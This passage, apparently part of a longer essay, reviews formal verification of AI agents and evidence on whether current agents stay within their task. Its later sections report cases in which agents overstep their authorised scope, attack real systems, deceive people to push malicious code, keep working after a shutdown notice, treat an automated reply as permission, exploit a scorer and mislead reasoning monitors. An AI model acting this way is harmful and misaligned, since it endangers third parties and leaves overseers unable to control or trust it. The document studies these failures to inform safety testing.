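This second certificate puts the risk from 20 steps away at about 4 in a million. To support that figure by testing alone, the hospital would need over 700,000 clean runs. To support the claim that a step goes towards the stairs with probability at most 0.35, it needs only about 250 recorded steps, if 30% of them go that way. The certificate needs less data only because the model assumes that the steps are independent and have the same probabilities everywhere. If a wheel that slips once is likely to slip again, both certificates could be badly wrong.

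### What engineers have verified so far

Engineers have had most success verifying software, since a program's code largely determines what it does. One example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) of roughly 10,000 lines. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan from May 2026, that the US defence agency DARPA used verified components such as seL4 in its HACMS programme. In real systems, including a manned helicopter, the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system.

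A learned world model is much harder to verify than a kernel like seL4, because people wrote seL4 with the proof in mind, whereas training produced LeWorldModel's 15 million parameters. In many neural networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is a linear function once we know which units are on. A verifier could check each on-off pattern separately, but a network with only 300 such units can have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verification tools can rule out large groups of patterns at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

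Ammann proposes training a second network to serve as the certificate, instead of having somebody devise a formula like (3/7)^*x*. A small, trusted program then checks the trained network. Scale is still a problem, because the checker has to show that the learned function never rises on average from any state, including states not sampled during training.

### World models designed for verification

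Delgrange argues that engineers should verify an agent while it is still learning, because its environment and goals may keep changing. In his February 2026 proposal, the agent learns a world model that a verifier can analyse throughout. The verifier issues certificates that the agent meets its specification in the model and that the model is close enough to the real environment. The second certificate was missing in the staircase example.

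The agent's reward would come directly from a formula such as "eventually deliver, and never collide". Learning from standard temporal logic is intractable in general, so Delgrange suggests a version that gives later events less weight, which agents can learn efficiently. To keep learning from making the robot worse, he builds on safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every world model that fits its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. If the floor of a new shortcut is slippery in one of these models, the robot keeps to its old route until it has the data to reject that model.

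Delgrange proposes that, in unfamiliar surroundings, a language model write a small world model as a program. A model checker, software that compares a model's possible behaviours with a formula, would look for mistakes and return counterexamples to help the language model fix them. The language model could also revise the specification, for example when a blocked corridor makes part of it impossible to meet. A hospital should be careful with such revisions. If the only open route passes through a ward that is off limits, the easiest way to make the delivery provable is to delete the rule about the ward. A valid proof would then show only that the delivery meets a specification the hospital never agreed to.

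The proposal is a research agenda, with no working system yet. Delgrange cites earlier work that measured how far a learned model differs from its environment. He says current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume the data don't change, which is no longer true once the agent starts behaving differently.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest public attempt mentioned in these proposals to build such guarantees. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded it since 2024, and its first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies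 its outputs.

The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but in November 2025 it cancelled the selection and put its effort into mathematical tools that general-purpose AI models could use. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, Dalrymple explains that he had come to think the programme would probably choose none of the applicants. Each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. As a first demonstration of the new approach, he suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

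Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the full new plan in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI to building tools because of the pace of AI progress and because, in her view, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Robots in human environments appear only in a long list of possible later applications.

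Because of the change, a hospital shouldn't expect the programme to demonstrate guarantees for physical agents soon. Such guarantees may still be possible, since neither of the stated reasons for the change is a failed proof. Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over proving, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. In the staircase example, an engineer could leave the algebra to a machine but would still have to check where the 0.3 came from.

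### Can a proof cover the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered machine comes with a proof about what it will do in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, even though they have attracted far more investment than hospital robots.

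Dickson thinks the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, we would have to simulate a human body for years, but in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. We would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. It only has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The second staircase certificate works like this, because it covers every probability up to 0.35. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that Dickson is wrong to say that the approach promises a failure rate of zero,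 because the specification may allow a small probability of harm.

It is harder to tell whether an over-approximation of a busy hospital would leave the robot able to do anything. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and another comment asked how anyone could produce one for human psychology.

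For a delivery robot, a simple one may be enough. Let the model assume only that people never move faster than 2 metres per second, in any direction. The robot in section 5 brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of *v* it needs *v*/1.5 seconds and *v*²/3 metres to stop. In that time a person can cover 2*v*/1.5 metres. If the nearest person is *d* metres away, the robot can't hit anyone while it is moving as long as

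*v²/3 + 4v/3 ≤ d*

When someone is 1 metre away, the robot may drive at about 0.65 metres per second, less than half its top speed. It would be slow on a crowded ward, but it would still deliver the medicine. The proof depends on working brakes and sensors that detect everyone, and it fails if a child runs faster than 2 metres per second. It doesn't require a model of what visitors want or where they are going.

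The example works because the hospital can describe this harm in terms of distance and speed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits well-understood fields such as electrical grids, but is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Its suggestion for biology is more ambitious: ruling out an infection by modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that biological proposals of this type need modelling far beyond the state of the art. He supports verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

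Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the robot runs the verified software, but they can't detect worn brake pads. The hospital would have to measure the stopping distance regularly, which supports Dickson's conclusion that guarantees about physical machines need continuing inspections.

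He also predicted that AI would not help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He had already accepted that AI could help with the proofs, and ARIA's change of course suggests that this help is arriving quickly. It is still unclear whether AI can also produce sound models of physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit enough for others to challenge. I think that is right, but explicit assumptions protect the hospital only if somebody checks them.

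### Arguments that control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broader claim that people can't fully control advanced AI. He points out that researchers are working on the problem without proof that it can be solved, and argues that it can't. He thinks the best we can hope for is safer AI, which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. But if the hardest case has no solution, the easier ones still might. He says that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program and that it is fully controllable. He leaves the cases in between for future work, and a delivery robot is one of them. His standard of complete safety is also stricter than a hospital's, since the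 hospital already accepts small risks from its lifts and porters.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and concludes that it is unattainable for systems with general or superhuman intelligence. Few machines that work among people would meet this definition. It is also stricter than safety requires, since the staircase certificate limits the robot's risk without predicting any of its steps.

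Haider's reasons include limits on what computers can calculate. The best-known such limit is undecidability, which we can apply to stop commands. Suppose a program *V* could examine any robot's code and always determine correctly whether the robot will ever ignore a stop command. An engineer could then write a robot program that runs *V* on its own code, ignores the next stop command if *V* predicts that the robot will always obey, and always obeys if *V* predicts that it will disobey. *V* would be wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

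This rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and the hospital can refuse to use any robot that gets this answer. Engineers can also design a system to make the proof easy. For example, they could put a small controller on its own processor between the planner and the motors. The controller reads the stop signal a hundred times a second. If the signal is on, the controller applies the brakes, and otherwise it passes on the planner's latest command.

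The controller has only two branches, so an engineer can prove that it sends the brake command within a hundredth of a second of receiving the signal. The proof holds whatever the planner computes, even if the planner has learned something that nobody understands. It doesn't rule out the planner avoiding the people who might send the signal, as in section 8. To rule that out, engineers would also have to analyse the planner and its world model.

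## How well do present agents keep to their task?

Nearly all the evidence comes from LLM agents, because people already use them for long, open-ended work. A planning agent might behave differently, so for each finding below we can ask whether an explicit world model and planner would have changed the result.

### ControlBench

Li and colleagues built ControlBench in 2026 to test controllability as they define it (section 1). It has 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six risk categories, such as tampering with trusted software, evading rules and gathering information about internal systems. They gave the tasks to an agent that combined OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use files, a command line and the web. Each run used an isolated container with fake passwords and keys.

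The agent failed to yield in 63% of tasks, meaning it made real progress towards something a restriction should have prevented. Li and colleagues then added safety skills, written rules of behaviour that the agent reads before it starts. The failure rate was 58% with a set of publicly available skills and 59% with a system that selected skills automatically. For gathering internal information, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three settings. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to get the same result.

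These figures are weaker evidence about obedience than they seem. The researchers generated candidate tasks with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something its makers forbid, so many tasks ask for something harmful under a harmless pretext. Suppose a visitor tells the hospital robot to open the drug cupboard so that he can test the lock. If the robot opens it, it has failed to refuse a harmful request, which is different from failing to obey when a nurse presses stop. The hospital would fix the first failure by deciding who may give orders and the second by changing how the robot handles the stop signal, but ControlBench combines both kinds in one score. A language model judged whether each run was harmful, and none of the six sample tasks in the paper includes a stop command.

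Some of the tasks also resemble legitimate work. In one, a user asks the agent to inspect low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, a request a technician might well make.

The effect of the added skills is also uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between two settings with 900 tasks each, so a fall of 5 points is only just distinguishable from noise. The agent without added skills also had more time to do harm, with up to 15 minutes per session compared with 10 for the others.

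A planning agent would probably do better on some of these tasks. Its guardrail could reject every plan that reads a password file, whatever reason the user gives. In the driver task, though, an honest technician and a thief ask for the same actions, which lead to the same predicted states, so a guardrail that checks only those states can't distinguish their requests.

### Tests with a shutdown notice

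Thorstad describes a more direct test of obedience by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. A language model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. Some leading models resisted, and Schlatter and colleagues concluded that such resistance may be difficult to eliminate in some systems and situations.

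Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also doubts that the experiment is strong evidence about cases where the request to shut down and the reasons for it are both clear. He distinguishes the claim that some models resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

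The same ambiguity could arise in the hospital. Suppose a nurse gives the robot five deliveries, and after the third it sees a notice on a screen that it will be switched off when it next asks for an address. If the robot works around the shutdown, and nobody has told it whether shutdown takes priority over the last two deliveries, it may be resisting control or trying to follow the nurse's instruction. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that shutdown takes priority and explaining why.

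Even if unclear instructions explain most of the resistance, the result should still worry a hospital, because in an emergency a nurse will shout "stop" without giving reasons or saying which of her earlier instructions no longer apply.

A planner could have the same problem. If its task cost counted unanswered questions and its world model predicted the effect of the script, disabling the script would lower the cost, as in the stop-button calculation in section 8. But engineers could compare the predicted costs of disabling the script and leaving it alone before they let the agent act.

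### When agents exceed their authority

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of these evaluations. It defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited in order to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

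A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a total of 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

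AISI concluded that the agents did this to complete their task. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI says the prompt named the systems in scope and several that were out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. Agents exceeded the scope in other runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. But the conditions were unusual enough that 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

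A planning agent could have done worse here, because its guardrails would have had no written rule against deceiving strangers to enforce. LLM agents at least learn something about such norms in training, which may be why five models stayed within the limits, although those models may just have been less capable. Restricting a planner to a short list of actions would have made it safer, but the same restriction would also have made an LLM agent safer.

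The July incident at Hugging Face (section 1) also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This only partly fits LeCun's remark that the agents were doing exactly what their operators had asked, since the operators presumably wanted solutions and not an investigation of the scorer. A planner with a learned cost can also exploit its scorer, as the robot in section 3 did when it left the medicine on a desk, but it doesn't need to know how the scorer works to do so.

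### Going ahead despite a prediction of harm

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four other incidents in September 2026. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

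Anthropic found two recurring faults in the models. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. By this account, they kept to their task very well, and did harm because they put it ahead of everything else.

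The models differed in how they responded to correction. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued as the evidence that it was on the real internet grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

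AISI then studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. In one version, AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express). When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub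 project in test*.

Mythos 5 could often predict the harm when asked, but nothing in the agent made its actions depend on that prediction. This is the best support in these findings for LeCun's design, because a planning agent with a hard limit never carries out a plan that its world model predicts will harm someone. An LLM agent can have a similar check, such as the gate that Zhao and colleagues tested (section 5), so the benefit comes from making the agent act on the prediction and doesn't require replacing the language model.

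However, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A world model with the same bias would predict no harm, so the guardrail would allow the plan.

Separating prediction from the pursuit of the task might reduce this bias. Anthropic showed the computer outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system than the model had been during the incident. Pursuing the task may have distorted the model's judgement, but the copies also hadn't seen the original statement that there was no internet access, so the experiment doesn't show how much the task contributed to the difference.

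A separate check should also not rely on the agent's own explanations. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the models' written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Its new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour. A planning agent's guardrail has some inherent protection against this problem, since it receives predicted states instead of arguments.

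### Clearer limits and newer models

In September 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would repeat the July behaviour in a simulation. The older GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets that were not on the list.

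GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Similarly, a hospital robot planning to use a closed corridor might ring the ward and get a recorded message. The hospital should therefore require specific approval from an authorised person, and have the robot treat any other reply as a refusal.

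These percentages don't measure how GPT-6 Astra behaves in everyday use. AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed it towards unusual solutions. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, since a model's belief that it is in a simulation may be a poor justification for what it plans to do next.

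OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI says the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both results can be true, because an agent may behave better on ordinary coding tasks but worse when a hard task has no easy permitted solution.

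The news site Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, as saying that large falls in specific kinds of misbehaviour look like "papering over specific problems". If he is right, a low rate of known failures is weak evidence about new ones. In Anthropic's September replication, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

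OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it took full control of part of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. That test measured capability, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had solved the scope problem. An error in the network's configuration also gave the models a shorter way in than the designers had intended, which shows how easily a boundary can fail.

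A firewall would be more useful than a world model for enforcing limits such as "contact only these computers", since it can block a connection without predicting anything. AISI (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A world model is useful for limits on consequences, such as "do not cause a shortage on another ward", where each action looks permissible but the whole sequence causes harm.

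### The missing comparison with planning agents

None of the experiments in this section included a planning agent. The robot systems in section 2 were given short tasks, a picture of the goal and no guardrail cost, so their success rates can't be compared with the figures here. To find out whether LeCun's design makes agents more controllable, researchers would have to give planning agents and the agents in this section the same open-ended job.

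One such job might be to keep a simulated ward stocked with medicines for a day. The agent could move around, order supplies, use lifts and send messages to staff. The test would measure:

- how much of the job the agent completes when nobody intervenes;
- how often it breaks a stated limit when the easiest solution breaks it, including on tasks with no permitted solution, where the agent should report that it can't finish;
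- how long it takes after a stop command for everything the agent has started to end, including orders and requests to other machines;
- whether it drops the old task completely when someone gives it a new one;
- whether it avoids or misleads people who could stop it, which researchers can check by comparing its behaviour on days when staff can stop it and days when they can't;
- how often it causes harm of a kind that the written limits don't mention.

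Both agents would need the same available actions and similar ability. An agent that can't send messages can't deceive anyone, and one that never gets near completing a difficult order has little opportunity to break the rules. Researchers should also test the LLM agent with and without a gate based on predictions, and the planning agent with and without its guardrails. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a better result came from the planner or from the added check.

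The test would need about 750 runs of each agent to distinguish a violation rate of 6% from one of 3% at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). Researchers should also hold back some situations until the end, so that developers can't train their agents on the particular failures that the test covers.

Researchers could record the predicted outcome of every plan the planning agent carried out and compare it with what happened. Suppose the agent empties another ward's store. If its world model had predicted this, the limits were missing or too weak. If the model had predicted a full store, the model was wrong.
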